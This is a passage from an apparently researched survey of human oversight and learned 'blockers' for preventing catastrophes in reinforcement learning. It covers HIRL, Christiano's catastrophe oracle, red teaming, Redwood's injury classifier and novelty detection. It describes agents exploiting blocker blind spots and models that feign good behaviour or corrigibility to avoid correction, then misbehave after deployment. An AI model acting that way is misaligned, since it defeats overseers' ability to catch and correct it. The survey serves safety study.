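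Agents that look for catastrophes would help with both, because they lower the ratio. Saunders and colleagues suggest agents that explore systematically and aggressively early on, so that they run into many dangers while the human is there. If one proposed action in ten were catastrophic, the overseer could collect 120 examples in 16 minutes and 300,000 in 28 days.

But the human has to stop every one of these attempts. An overseer who misses one in 1,000 would let through about 300 real catastrophes while collecting 300,000 examples. Evans's slides also suggest running the search in a simulator, which would be much safer, but then the blocker has to work just as well in the real world. In *Q&A with William Saunders*, Saunders said it would be better if the blocker could be trained before the agent starts learning.

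Agents that learn the task from less experience could raise or lower the human time needed. They would reach the last ledge in Montezuma's Revenge sooner, so the overseer could leave earlier. But in Pong they would learn to avoid the catastrophe zone sooner, and the overseer would wait longer for each new example.

The overseer could also explain what caused each catastrophe instead of only marking it. Saunders and colleagues warn that this adds to the work of labelling, but the addition may be small, because only the catastrophic observations need an explanation. In Pong, the overseer already spent 0.8 × 166 = 133 seconds watching for each catastrophe. An explanation that took another 133 seconds would double the time per example, but it would still save time overall if it cut the number of examples needed by more than half. With an agent that already avoids the zone, each example takes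 22 hours of watching, so a few minutes of explanation would add very little. It is not yet clear whether a network could make good use of the explanations.

Two further ideas could reduce the time people spend watching. The human could take breaks while the agent is in familiar situations, if something reliable called them back. Or people could label recordings afterwards. Evans notes that this would suit tasks too fast for live oversight and would let people play events in reverse to look for subtle causes. But any catastrophe in a recording has already happened, so labelling afterwards can limit the number of catastrophes but can't prevent them all.

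### Robots that learn from interventions

Robotics researchers have since cut the human time sharply, mostly by using interventions to teach the task. In *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025) trained a four-legged robot and a wheeled delivery robot without a reward signal. A person watched the robot and took over with a joystick when it went wrong. The robot learned to imitate the person's actions and to avoid the actions the person had interrupted. Each task took 2,000 steps at five steps a second, or about 7 minutes of supervision, and training finished within 15 minutes.

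The delivery robot then drove down a corridor using only camera images. In 20 trials of each kind, it passed static obstacles 85% of the time and walking people 90% of the time, and it made an emergency stop every time someone suddenly appeared in front of it. The robot failed a trial if it hit something or got stuck, so the failures weren't necessarily collisions. Stopping 20 times out of 20 shows, at 95% confidence, only that the robot fails to stop less than 14% of the time, and a rate close to 14% would be alarming for a machine that shares a corridor with people.

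For robot arms, the standard baseline is HIL-SERL, in which an operator corrects the arm throughout training. *UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) adds a program that detects when the arm has stopped making progress and steers it back to a promising position. Across five tasks, including inserting a memory module and folding a towel, the share of training steps under human intervention fell from 34.3% to 14.6%, and the success rate rose from 81% to 88%.

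A follow-up, *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), lets the program keep learning during training when to step in and when to hand back control. It can choose between the robot's own policy, a correction towards a demonstrated path, and a program written around the structure of the task. The table gives averages over five tasks. AutoSERL, one of the methods compared, recovers from failures by reusing a single demonstration.

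| Method | Steps under human control | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 54.03% | 83.67% |
| AutoSERL | 14.29% | 73.67% |
| UniIntervene | 18.84% | 83.67% |
| UniIntervene++ | 0.77% | 89.67% |

Training took between 29 and 131 minutes per task. In the longest run, a ring-moving task, the operator controlled the arm for 0.3% of the steps, or about 24 seconds.

Unlike the HIRL formula, these percentages leave out the time a person spends watching. The overseer in Pong intervened in one observation in 166, or 0.6%, but had to watch for more than four hours. In UniIntervene++, a human can override the arm for safety, and Lin and colleagues report that this happened mainly early on, when the untrained policy could enter unsafe states. If someone has to be ready to do this, they may have to be present for the full 131 minutes. The 0.77% also leaves out the work of preparing the demonstration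 and the task program. Without the task program, the arm never succeeded at either of the two tasks Lin and colleagues tested this way.

Most of this research aims to reduce failures and the operator's work, but accepts that some failures will happen. Deng and colleagues argue that the main burden on humans comes from attempts that are "not unsafe yet fail to progress". Their objective is the task reward minus a penalty each time a human intervenes, with no separate term for catastrophes. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) goes further and instructs operators when to let the robot fail. Operators complete the task themselves for the first three to five episodes. After that, if the robot goes badly off course, they let it explore within its safety limits until time runs out, and help again only after five failures in a row. This is sensible when the worst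 outcome is an unfolded towel, but an overseer in HIRL could never let a catastrophe happen this way.

The difference in aims also affects whether anyone could train a blocker on this kind of data. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot arm on three tasks. They tended to step in when progress had stalled for a while. The robot's action at that moment scored nearly the same on a separately trained value function whether or not the person intervened. The corrections were often poor too, and treating them as hints about what to explore instead of as examples to copy gave 10–50% higher success. HIRL's blocker takes only the current screen and the proposed action as input, so it would have difficulty predicting such interventions. Even if it succeeded, it would have learned to recognise when a robot is stuck rather than when it is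 about to hurt someone.

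## Why catastrophes missing from the training data were the hard part

More hours of oversight would give a blocker more examples, but only of what the agent does while someone is watching. In Road Runner, the agent found its new way of dying millions of frames after the overseers had left. The difficulty has four parts:

1. The blocker learns from the actions that an early, clumsy agent proposes.
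2. The agent keeps learning after the human leaves, so it reaches new situations and proposes different actions in them.
3. The usual guarantees for a learned classifier hold only if later data resemble the training data.
4. The goal is no catastrophes at all, so a low average error rate isn't enough.

Examples held back from training were not a fair test of HIRL's blocker, because the agent kept changing. HIRL also could not rely on people to correct the blocker after each catastrophe, because even a few catastrophes were unacceptable.

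### A guarantee for familiar data only

The standard guarantee is that a classifier trained on enough examples drawn at random from some source will probably make few errors on new examples from the same source. But the guarantee doesn't limit which examples the classifier gets wrong.

Suppose a blocker misjudges every frame in which the agent is in one corner of the screen, and no others. If the early agent is there in one frame in 10,000, the blocker's error rate is 0.01%, and a test on 5,000 random frames has a 61% chance of including none from the corner. If the agent later spends a fifth of its time there, the error rate rises to 20%, although the blocker hasn't changed. If the early agent never went there at all, its data give no upper bound on the blocker's error rate in that corner.

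Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that this distributional shift makes the blocker's task different from ordinary classification. The fear model has the same problem, which adds the extra term in Theorem 2. Good results on familiar data don't guarantee that a network will judge unfamiliar cases correctly, though it may. The Pong blocker, for example, correctly blocked "Down" when the paddle was closer to the forbidden zone than in any frame of its training data.

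### Few mistakes on average, or none at all

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, point out that nearly all of learning theory assumes no single mistake is too harmful. An algorithm usually counts as successful if its average shortfall per step, compared with a good policy, shrinks towards zero as runs get longer. An agent can meet that standard even if it causes more catastrophes in longer runs. Suppose its chance of a catastrophe at each step is 1/√T in a run of T steps. In a run of 10,000 steps, the chance is 1% per step and the expected number of catastrophes is 100. In a run of a million steps, the chance falls to 0.1% per step, but the expected number rises to 1,000.

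Plaut and colleagues therefore consider the agent's chance of getting through the whole run without a catastrophe, which is the product of its probabilities of avoiding one at each step. The agent can ask a mentor to show it what to do instead of choosing an action itself. The agent's regret is the mentor's chance of getting through the run minus its own.

The agent can also reuse what the mentor taught it in similar situations. Plaut and colleagues assume that reusing an action from a situation at distance d changes the probability of safety by at most L × d, where L is a constant. If L is 0.1, reusing an action from a situation at distance 0.2 lowers that probability by at most two percentage points.

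They prove that even with this assumption, an agent must in general either ask the mentor constantly or be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. This holds even if the mentor never makes a mistake. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a known family that an agent could learn in the ordinary setting, where mistakes are recoverable, they give an algorithm whose regret and share of steps spent asking both approach zero as the run gets longer.

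The negative result concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that a blocker must fail in a simple game like Pong. But the positive result doesn't cover HIRL, because in HIRL the human leaves for good and the blocker never asks for help. Saunders and colleagues note that any rule for calling the human back must have no false negatives. For any new kind of catastrophe, the system must either block the action or make sure that the human is watching, so the hard problem becomes recognising what is unfamiliar.

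### How soon an agent finds a miss

An agent that explores makes rare errors much more likely to matter. Suppose a blocker misses one way of dying in 1,000, and the agent tries n different ways, each with the same independent chance of getting through. The chance of at least one miss is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

| Ways tried | Chance of at least one miss |
|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% |

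If a blocker misses one catastrophic action in a thousand, it will miss ten on average over 10,000 attempts, and the chance that it catches them all is about one in 22,000. To have a 99% chance of catching all 10,000, it would need a miss rate of about one in a million.

The agent's attempts may not be independent. If its 10,000 attempts are small variations on ten ways of dying, and the blocker treats all variations of each way alike, the chance that the blocker misses any of them is only about 1%. But the miss rate may be higher for ways of dying that weren't in the training data. If it were one in 100, the agent would need only about 460 independent attempts to have a 99% chance of getting at least one past the blocker.

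Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used a formula that doesn't need every attempt to have the same chance of success. They studied requests for dangerous information, such as how to make chlorine gas. If request i gets a harmful answer with probability pᵢ, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

A few requests often account for most of the risk. For example, if one of 10,000 requests succeeds half the time and each of the others succeeds one time in a million, the total risk is about 50%, but a random test of 100 requests has only a 1% chance of including the dangerous one.

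Jones and colleagues estimated the probability of a harmful answer for each request instead of checking whether one answer was harmful. They extrapolated from the riskiest requests in a small test. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk for 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. A test with no failures can therefore still give a useful warning. But their method assumes that later requests come from the same source as the test requests, and the simulated attackers didn't adapt, so a forecast based on a learning agent's early attempts could be much too low.

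In HIRL, the blocker's penalties also change what the agent attempts. Suppose an agent tries 1,000 ways of dying equally often, and the blocker misses one. If the penalties make the other 999 a thousand times rarer while the missed one stays as common as before, the missed one will make up about half of these attempts. The blocker's miss rate rises from 0.1% to about 50%, even though the blocker hasn't changed.

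Missing a catastrophe is even worse when the catastrophe earns points, as in Road Runner, because the agent can learn to repeat it. An agent that first finds such a miss on its 1,000th of 10,000 attempts could repeat it on every later attempt and die about 9,000 times. If each attempt instead had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of a miss, the expected number of deaths would be ten.

### Judging catastrophes before they happen

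More than a year before the HIRL paper, Paul Christiano's *Learning with catastrophes* (2016) described a form of training in which a human could judge catastrophes that had never occurred.

In his model, the agent acts in a series of episodes. Each episode produces a transcript of everything the agent observed and did, and a reward between 0 and 1. A catastrophe oracle, which could be a quality analyst who reads the transcript, decides whether it is catastrophic. The oracle can judge any sequence of observations and actions, including invented ones, such as a car speeding through fog towards a school crossing. Training can therefore start before the agent has done anything in the real world.

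The oracle should label a transcript catastrophic only if the agent made a catastrophically bad decision and the observations were plausible enough that we could expect the agent to handle them. Without the plausibility requirement, the agent might have to prepare for a world in which every sensor reading is false.

During a real episode, the agent has no time to consult the oracle, and a single catastrophic transcript counts as failure. Christiano therefore measures the probability of a catastrophe separately from the total reward if none occurs. A high score can't make up for a catastrophe, whereas it could for the intrinsic fear agent in Seaquest. He also describes a version in which only performance after a separate training period counts, so catastrophes during training aren't penalized.

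If the oracle could answer unlimited questions, an existing learning algorithm could be made safe by "hardening" it before each episode:

1. Run the agent in every possible environment and record the transcripts.
2. If one of them is catastrophic, add it to the training data with a reward of −1, let the agent learn from it, and start again.
3. When the search finds no more catastrophes, begin the real episode.

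Christiano notes that this process must end if the learning algorithm is competent. It finds at most as many catastrophes as the algorithm needs to learn the best catastrophe-free policy, plus one for each episode. Because the search covers every environment, the real environment doesn't have to resemble the training data. The search runs again before every episode, so it would also catch any catastrophic behaviour that returned through forgetting.

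The exhaustive search makes the procedure impractical. If an episode has 20 steps and the environment can respond in ten ways at each step, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences. Checking them all once at a billion per second would take about 3,200 years, and the agent needs another search after every correction. A practical method would have to find the dangerous sequences without checking every one.

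*Online Learning 2*, which develops an idea from the AI alignment researcher Jessica Taylor, shows how much a good guess about which inputs are dangerous could help. A learner tests several candidate policies in a setting where catastrophes do no real harm, then chooses one to use. At least one candidate must carry no risk, and the learner's guess must contain a "grain of truth", meaning that it can't give too little weight to any input that matters.

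If one input in a million leads to a catastrophe, the learner needs about three million random samples for a 95% chance of seeing one. If it uses a guess about where the catastrophes are to choose its samples, and one in 100 of those leads to a catastrophe, it needs about 300. But if the guess leaves out the top right corner of Road Runner's screen, more samples won't reveal the danger there. *Online Learning 2* acknowledges that finding a good enough guess for every candidate may be very difficult.

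Christiano's model and HIRL make different demands on the human:

| | HIRL | *Learning with catastrophes* |
|---|---|---|
| What the human judges | One proposed action in the current state | A whole transcript |
| Source of the examples | The agent's own attempts | Any real or invented situation |
| Human help during real episodes | Yes, in the human oversight phase | None |
| Protection afterwards | A separate blocker | The agent's own training |

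HIRL's human only has to recognise an immediate danger, whereas Christiano's judge sees how a situation develops and can flag an early mistake that makes a later crash unavoidable. But someone has to invent the situations, including the ones that will matter. A death in the top right corner could have been in the training data before the agent discovered it, if somebody had thought of it or a search had found it.

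### Can any policy always be safe?

In his post, Christiano assumes that some policies never produce a catastrophic transcript, whatever the environment does. Rohin Shah questioned this assumption in the comments when the post reappeared in 2019.

Shah argued that the assumption fails if the environment can do anything computable and the oracle judges only outcomes. For any outcome the oracle would call a catastrophe, some environment produces it whatever the agent does. Researchers must therefore either restrict the possible environments or judge the agent's decisions as well as the outcomes.

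The commenter rmoehn replied that Christiano's oracle already sees the agent's actions and looks for a bad decision. Shah said he knew this, but that it changed the goal. Training would then cover only catastrophes the agent could have foreseen, whereas the post seemed to promise that none would happen. Rmoehn suggested that an agent required to prevent every catastrophe might neglect its main task to guard against remote dangers. The two agreed that the post should have said that the oracle must be able to tell when an agent is responsible for a catastrophe.

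Shah's objection narrows the goal but doesn't make the framework useless. If a pedestrian steps out one metre in front of a car doing 50 km/h, no driver can stop in time. Either the oracle must not count the collision as a catastrophe, or it must classify driving at that speed near pedestrians as the catastrophic decision. Somebody has to decide how much caution to require, and a stricter standard will reduce the agent's reward. This question didn't arise in the Atari tests because the player could normally prevent the catastrophes with a simple move.

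### Would a corrigible agent need this training?

Shah also wondered whether the training was necessary. A corrigible agent, one that accepts correction from people, might know enough to avoid catastrophes even if it wasn't very capable. He still supported research on stronger guarantees, but thought corrigibility alone might be enough if those guarantees proved too difficult or expensive.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer, replied that an agent might need this training to become corrigible. Without it, the agent could seem corrigible in every training situation and then pursue a harmful goal after deployment. He quoted a later argument by Christiano that good average performance on the training distribution isn't enough when a failure could quickly cause irreversible damage. Shah found this persuasive.

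Dai's reply applies the argument about distributional shift to accepting correction as well as recognising catastrophes, because an agent would have to learn both from limited examples. Accepting correction, or corrigibility, might still be easier to learn than a long list of dangers, since it is a single disposition that applies in many situations. But the exchange included no evidence that it would generalise better.

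Another commenter, avturchin, proposed training a separate network to predict the oracle's judgements, which the agent could consult when it had no time to ask the real oracle. This is close to HIRL's blocker, and it would bring back the risk of errors on unfamiliar cases. To reduce that risk, avturchin suggested the agent choose only plans the network would still accept after small changes. A car could then reject a plan to drift between two pedestrians because a slight deviation would hit one. This could help with plans that are only just safe, but if the network misjudges a whole region of similar plans, it will accept the variations too.

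### Catastrophes the judge can't recognise

All of these methods depend on someone who can recognise a catastrophe. Christiano thought a human could do this for weak AI systems, but a powerful one might take catastrophic actions that look harmless. For example, it might propose software changes that each look routine but together disable a safety system. A blocker trained on the human's decisions would learn to approve them. More labels wouldn't help, because the human would make the same mistake each time.

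Christiano proposed using a team of humans and AI systems that is more competent than the system it judges. The team must also learn what the agent knows about whether its action is good, which is called the informed oversight problem. Greater competence doesn't guarantee this. For example, even a teacher who is much better read than a student may not know that the student copied an essay from an obscure book. Jessica Taylor's *informed oversight* discusses letting the overseer see the agent's reasoning as well as its action. This would reveal more, but the overseer would have to understand how the agent thinks.

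In *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, William Saunders, the first author of the HIRL paper, proposed penalising a forbidden action more heavily the less likely the overseer is to detect it. If the action earns 10 points and the overseer detects it 1% of the time, a penalty of more than 1,000 points makes its expected value negative. This could discourage an agent that knows the action is forbidden, but it doesn't block the action. It also doesn't work for a catastrophe that no overseer can recognise, because the chance of detection is zero.

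In AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), Ziegler, an AI safety researcher, credits Christiano with dividing the alignment problem into two main parts: the difficulty people have in judging whether an AI system's actions are good, and avoiding catastrophes. The Atari experiments tested little of the first, because anyone can see when a paddle is too low or a cartoon bird has died. Road Runner therefore shows that a blocker can fail even when its human teachers would easily recognise the catastrophe.

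*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that optimising AI agents that do safety research concentrates their mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. The same can happen to an agent trained with a blocker, because training discourages only the mistakes the blocker catches. The paper also warns that AI systems with the same weights, training data or training methods may make similar errors.

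Shared blind spots are a problem for Christiano's proposed team of judges. If three judges each miss 10% of catastrophes independently, all three will miss only 0.1% of them, but if they share the same blind spot, they will still miss 10% together. An AI judge closely related to the agent could share the agent's blind spots and add little protection, even if it is very capable.

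## Ways proposed to catch unseen catastrophes, and how they did

Researchers have proposed three main ways to catch catastrophes that were missing from a detector's training data. People can look for the detector's mistakes before the agent finds them, a program can call the human back when a situation looks unfamiliar, or the agent can learn to predict the results of its actions.

### Red teams and crash tests

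A red team is a group of people who deliberately try to make a system fail, so that its designers can fix the weaknesses they find. Paul Christiano had discussed red teams as well as the catastrophe oracle, as *Online Learning 2* notes, and the HIRL team adapted the idea to the blocker:

1. The red team invents dangerous behaviour that the blocker should find hard to classify. For a chatbot, this could be a wide range of offensive messages. For a car, it could be driving too fast or off the road, either in a realistic simulator or on a closed circuit.
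2. The researchers check whether the blocker stops each example.
3. If it misses some, they train it on more real-world examples and on the red team's.
4. The red team tries to defeat the improved blocker.

A red team can collect examples of a danger before the agent reaches it. In Montezuma's Revenge, it could do this on the first day by starting the game beside a ledge in the last room, which would let the blocker take over from the human much sooner.

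The HIRL team also suggested a crash-test phase, in which the agent is free to cause catastrophes because they aren't real. For example, a car could drive on a private road with dummies as passengers. Many people could share the work of labeling recordings afterward, when they can see what each action led to.

Both proposals depend on realistic and complete practice. A crash test can't reveal a danger that the simulator leaves out, and a red team can only stage dangers that somebody has thought of. *Online Learning 2* adds that failures in a training simulation are no longer harmless if the AI system can escape it.

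DeepMind's *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* presents ReQueST, which generates hypothetical states and asks a person to label them with rewards. In one test, a navigation task with a goal and a trap, some of the generated states were in and around the trap, so the reward model could learn where it was before the agent ever fell in. The agent trained with that reward model never crashed into the trap. Methods adapted from earlier work didn't learn about the trap and wrongly extended the goal region. The result is encouraging, but ReQueST only works if it can generate states that contain the danger.

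### Why searching may never be enough

In February 2018, Christiano considered automating more of the search through adversarial training. A second AI system, the adversary, looks for inputs that make the first fail catastrophically, and the first then trains on them.

Christiano's main worry was that the adversary would probably miss something however long it searched. Suppose the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds to find, twice as long as the one before. Testing for a thousand times longer then finds only about ten more failures, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. If a million copies of the system are used for as long as the testing lasted, and come across failures at the same rate, they will find about 20 that the testers missed. Christiano thought some such gap was inevitable because nature is far more complex than any training procedure.

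The doubling is only an illustration. If many failures have the same cause, fixing one could remove others that nobody has found yet.

A commenter thought that an adversary with enough extra information might find every failure, but that it would be very hard to know that it had found them all. Designers can't rely on even a faultless blocker unless they have good reason to believe it is faultless. The exhaustive search in *Learning with catastrophes* would provide that reason, but nobody can carry it out.

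### A filter for injuries in stories

Christiano also proposed the project that Ziegler, Nix and colleagues carried out at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and described in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022). A language model read three sentences of a story and had to write the next one without introducing a new physical injury. Ziegler explained on AXRP that injuries stood in for catastrophic behaviour by a future AI system.

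A classifier scored each sentence the story generator proposed, and if it rejected one, the generator wrote another. This is essentially a blocker for text, but its concept is much harder to learn than the forbidden zone in Pong, because a sentence can describe an injury directly or only imply it.

The first classifier learned from 166,210 labelled examples. The researchers then improved it in three rounds:

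1. Contractors wrote injurious examples that the classifier rated as safe.
2. The language model GPT-3 paraphrased those examples, and the researchers kept the paraphrases that still got past the classifier.
3. Contractors used a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the score and suggested replacements that would lower it.

People labelled the examples from each round, and the researchers added them to the training data. They removed an equal number of ordinary examples each time so they could compare the classifiers fairly.

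They also made the classifiers so cautious that a score of only about 0.2% was enough to reject a sentence. The table compares the first classifier with the final one.

| | First classifier | Final classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries missed on ordinary test data | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Harmless examples rejected | 25.5% | 24.5% |
| Time for a contractor to fool it without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
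| Time for a contractor to fool it with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

Missing two injuries in 2,447 is a rate of about 0.08%, but the true rate could be as high as about 0.26% at 95% confidence. The test was too small to show whether adversarial training had made ordinary failures rarer.

The low miss rate came largely from the strict threshold, as Ziegler and colleagues acknowledge. Rejecting a quarter of harmless sentences barely reduced quality, because the generator could write another. Raters preferred the final classifier's filtered sentences to unfiltered ones 49.4% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss of quality. An agent in Road Runner, however, has only a few moves at any moment, so a blocker that refused a quarter of the safe ones might sometimes leave it with no way to escape the Coyote.

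Adversarial training made the classifier harder to fool on purpose. According to the abstract of the conference version by Ziegler and colleagues, the time needed to fool it without the tool tripled. The figures in the table give a best estimate of 2.2 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 3.5, which includes a tripling.

Even so, 26 minutes is not much of an obstacle to a determined attacker. Ten more doublings would raise it to about 18 days of continuous work, but the first doubling took three rounds of training. When a reader made a similar objection, one of the researchers replied that the project had made more progress on attack than on defence.

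The attack tools are useful in themselves. The team estimated that finding one failure of the first classifier would cost about $10,000 by labelling random examples and about $8 by having a contractor use the tool.

Some evidence also suggested that the remaining failures were less serious. In the worst of ten sampled failures of the first classifier, one character tells another to look at his hand, adding that it is his only one. In the worst of ten for the final classifier, a dead woman sees her father smiling at her in the afterlife, which implies only that he died earlier. But this comparison rests on one researcher's ratings of those examples, and team members who attacked the classifiers could still find examples of direct injury.

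The examples that fooled the final classifier worked nearly as well on earlier classifiers. This suggests that they exploited old weaknesses that training had not yet removed, and that training had created few new ones.

According to *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (2022), the project originally aimed to build a system that, as far as the team could tell, never produced an injury. The team later said its first announcement had been too positive, given the fairly weak results.

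The classifier had 304 million parameters, which was small for a language model even in 2022. Ziegler and colleagues expected a larger model to do much better, but they thought the basic problem would remain because even the best models of the time failed to understand many things that people understand. They also called for more efficient ways to measure very low failure rates. The 2025 forecasts by Jones and colleagues are one later attempt to do this.

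### Failures that nobody can reproduce in a test

Testers might suspect that a system would fail in a certain situation but be unable to create that situation. The Redwood team imagined a model that misbehaves only when it sees a valid Bitcoin transaction record long enough to show that the year is 2030. An adversary could know this and still be unable to produce the record, because that would take too much computing power.

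Relaxed adversarial training would let the adversary describe a situation without constructing it. This might matter because, as *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* explains, a model could learn what its training rewards and behave well only to avoid being changed. Such a model might pass every test its designers could build, then misbehave when it recognised a situation they couldn't imitate.

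Christiano considered two other methods in 2018. One was verification, a mathematical proof that no input makes the system behave badly. This requires an exact definition of bad behaviour. A programmer could define it in Pong using the paddle's position, but nobody could exactly define which sentences imply an injury. Christiano suggested using a slow, reliable model of the overseer as the definition. The commenter doubted this was practical, because a proof might require running that model far more often than training did.

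The other method was transparency, which means examining how a network reaches its decisions. Christiano was most hopeful about using it to find what he called malign failures, in which a system uses its intelligence to do something actively harmful. He argued that because training made parts of the network intelligent, those parts must do something on the training data, so researchers could look for warning signs there. This helps less with a failure like Road Runner's, where the blocker misjudged a screen.

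Christiano also warned against repeatedly training away the failures that transparency reveals. If researchers can recognise only some kinds of failure, they may end up with a system that has only the kinds they can't recognise. He thought they should treat a potential catastrophe found through transparency as a near miss and seriously rethink the project.

### Calling the human back

The HIRL team also proposed alternating between human and automatic oversight. The human would leave once the blocker had enough data and return when the agent began to reach unfamiliar states. The blocker could then learn from the human's new decisions before taking over again.

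This requires a novelty detector, a program that recognises when a situation differs from those in the training data. A false alarm only takes a moment of the human's time to check a familiar screen. But if the detector misses something new, the blocker has to judge a case it may never have learned about, with nobody watching. The HIRL team therefore allowed false alarms but no misses.

With too many false alarms, though, a human would have to go back to supervising permanently. In the 16-million-frame Pong run, a false alarm rate of 1% would mean 160,000 calls to a human. A rate of 0.01% would still mean 1,600, and each call would have to reach someone quickly enough for them to act.

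The HIRL team described robust novelty detection as an open problem. A learned novelty detector has the same difficulty as the blocker, because it must be reliable on data unlike its training data. Almost every screen is new in some trivial way, so the detector has to pick out the differences that matter. It also can't help if the blocker learned from wrong labels, because the mislabelled situations are already in the training data and the detector won't flag them as new.

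### Lava in a small grid

One way to detect unfamiliar situations is to use an ensemble, a group of separately trained networks, and check whether the networks agree. Networks with different starting weights usually learn similar answers for situations in their training data, but may give different answers elsewhere.

Kenton, Filos and colleagues, including Evans, who had worked on HIRL, tested an ensemble and a blocker in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (2019). They assumed that the agent could experience catastrophes safely in a simulator and asked whether it would then avoid the same kind of danger in new environments.

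Each test environment was a five-by-five grid with one goal and one square of lava. The agent had 50 steps to reach the goal, and stepping into the lava counted as a catastrophe. In one version the agent saw the whole grid, while in a harder version it saw only the squares around it and uncovered the map as it moved.

An ordinary DQN still stepped into lava in new grids after training on 1,000 others, although agents could perform perfectly on the grids they had trained on. Kenton and colleagues compared it with several modified agents:

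- The ensemble agent averaged the Q-values of nine DQNs. In one example, a single network preferred to move into the lava, but the average of all nine favoured a safe move.
- The blocker agent used a classifier trained on the DQN's own catastrophes in the simulator, with no human labels. If the classifier rejected an action, the agent tried the one with the next highest Q-value. If it rejected them all, the episode ended.
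- A third agent combined the ensemble with the blocker.

Most of these changes reduced catastrophes, even with very few training grids. But with more than 100 training grids, the agent with a blocker reached the goal less often than the ordinary DQN, possibly because the blocker rejected too many safe moves.

Ending the episode is a safe option when every action looks dangerous, but HIRL didn't have that option in Road Runner, where the blocker always had to let one action through. A delivery robot might be able to stop and wait, but a car on a motorway often can't.

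### Jumping into lava

Kenton and colleagues then tried a harder environment, a simplified version of CoinRun. The agent runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin, and falling into lava is the catastrophe. They trained five PPO agents separately on each of four sets of levels, containing 10, 25, 50 and 200 levels, then combined the five agents' choices by majority vote or by averaging.

The ensembles did slightly better than a single agent after training on 10 levels, but overall they did not significantly reduce catastrophes. Kenton and colleagues suspect this is because CoinRun's catastrophes aren't locally avoidable. In the grid, the agent reaches the lava one step after choosing the wrong move, but in CoinRun it lands in the lava several steps after jumping and can't avoid it once in the air. They reported no test of a blocker in CoinRun, but one like the grid's would have the same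 problem, because it learns to reject only the last action before a catastrophe.

They also tested whether the ensemble could signal when it needed help. Each of the five agents estimated the return from the current state. The warning signal combined the average of these estimates with their standard deviation, which measures how much they disagree. Suppose all five agents estimate 4 in one state, while in another, four estimate 5 and the fifth estimates 0. The average is 4 both times, but the standard deviation is 0 in the first state and 2 in the second. The disagreement might mean that the fifth agent's low estimate reflects a real danger, or that the situation is unfamiliar to all five.

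Adding disagreement to the signal improved predictions across 1,000 new levels most when the agents had trained on only 10 levels and the catastrophe was one step away. It helped less when they had trained on more levels or when the researchers asked for a warning up to ten steps ahead.

The warnings were most accurate one step before the agent reached the lava, but by then it was already in the air, and a human who took over the controls couldn't save it. A useful system would have to warn before the jump, and predicting that far ahead was much harder.

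The test levels also came from the same source as the training levels, and every agent had encountered lava in training. The agents therefore had to recognise a familiar danger in a new place, which is easier than recognising a new kind of danger. An ensemble may not help with new kinds of danger, because networks trained on the same data can give the same wrong answer.

### Novelty detection in later robot training

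Robotics researchers have since used novelty to help decide when to involve a human. *UniIntervene++* describes this development in its related-work section. In DAgger, an expert shows the robot what to do in the states that the robot itself reaches. In HG-DAgger, a human supervisor decides when to take over. ThriftyDAgger bases that decision on how novel and how risky the situation is.

According to *UniIntervene++*, published in October 2026, systems that learn from human interventions still generally rely on the operator to watch the robot, decide when to step in and supply the correction. The paper's own program takes over most of that work but still has a human as a backup.

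### Predicting where an action leads

With a learned model of the environment, an agent could avoid catastrophes caused by actions taken several steps earlier. For example, an agent that can predict where a jump will land can reject the jump while still on the ground.

The hybrid agent in *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* used a neural network model that predicted the next state and reward from the current state and a proposed action. The catastrophe was stepping into fire in one grid world and into water in the other, Island Navigation.

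Prakash and colleagues trained this hybrid agent in three stages:

1. The agent moved at random for 50 episodes while the network learned to predict the results.
2. For the next 150 episodes, the agent planned with the network. At each step it generated many random sequences of actions, used the network to predict their rewards, and took the first action of the best sequence.
3. An ordinary policy-gradient agent started from the successful episodes of the second stage and trained for another 1,000 episodes.

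A human blocked dangerous actions during the first 25 episodes, for up to 1,000 steps, and then a trained blocker took over. For comparison, the researchers trained an ordinary policy-gradient agent for all 1,200 episodes.

The table gives the number of catastrophes without a blocker, and the number with a blocker as a percentage of that figure.

| Agent | Fire, no blocker | Remaining with blocker | Water, no blocker | Remaining with blocker |
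|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | 162 | 33% | 188 | 84% |
| Hybrid | 49 | 14% | 100 | 22% |

Even without a blocker, the hybrid agent had far fewer catastrophes. It also earned the maximum reward in both environments, which the ordinary agent never did. The learned model therefore seems to have helped with both safety and performance, but neither grid tested it on dangers several steps ahead, because in both a catastrophe comes immediately after the wrong move.

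### A good test score and 22 catastrophes

Prakash and colleagues also used examples held back from training to compare two Island Navigation blockers, one trained on data from the hybrid agent and the other on data from the ordinary agent. Accuracy is the proportion of all actions that the blocker classified correctly, and recall is the proportion of dangerous actions that it caught.

| Steps overseen by a human | Hybrid data: accuracy | Hybrid data: recall | Ordinary data: accuracy | Ordinary data: recall |
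|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 78% | 100% | 57% | 98% |
| 750 | 85% | 92% | 55% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 89% | 100% | 78% | 96% |
| 2,000 | 100% | 100% | 86% | 100% |

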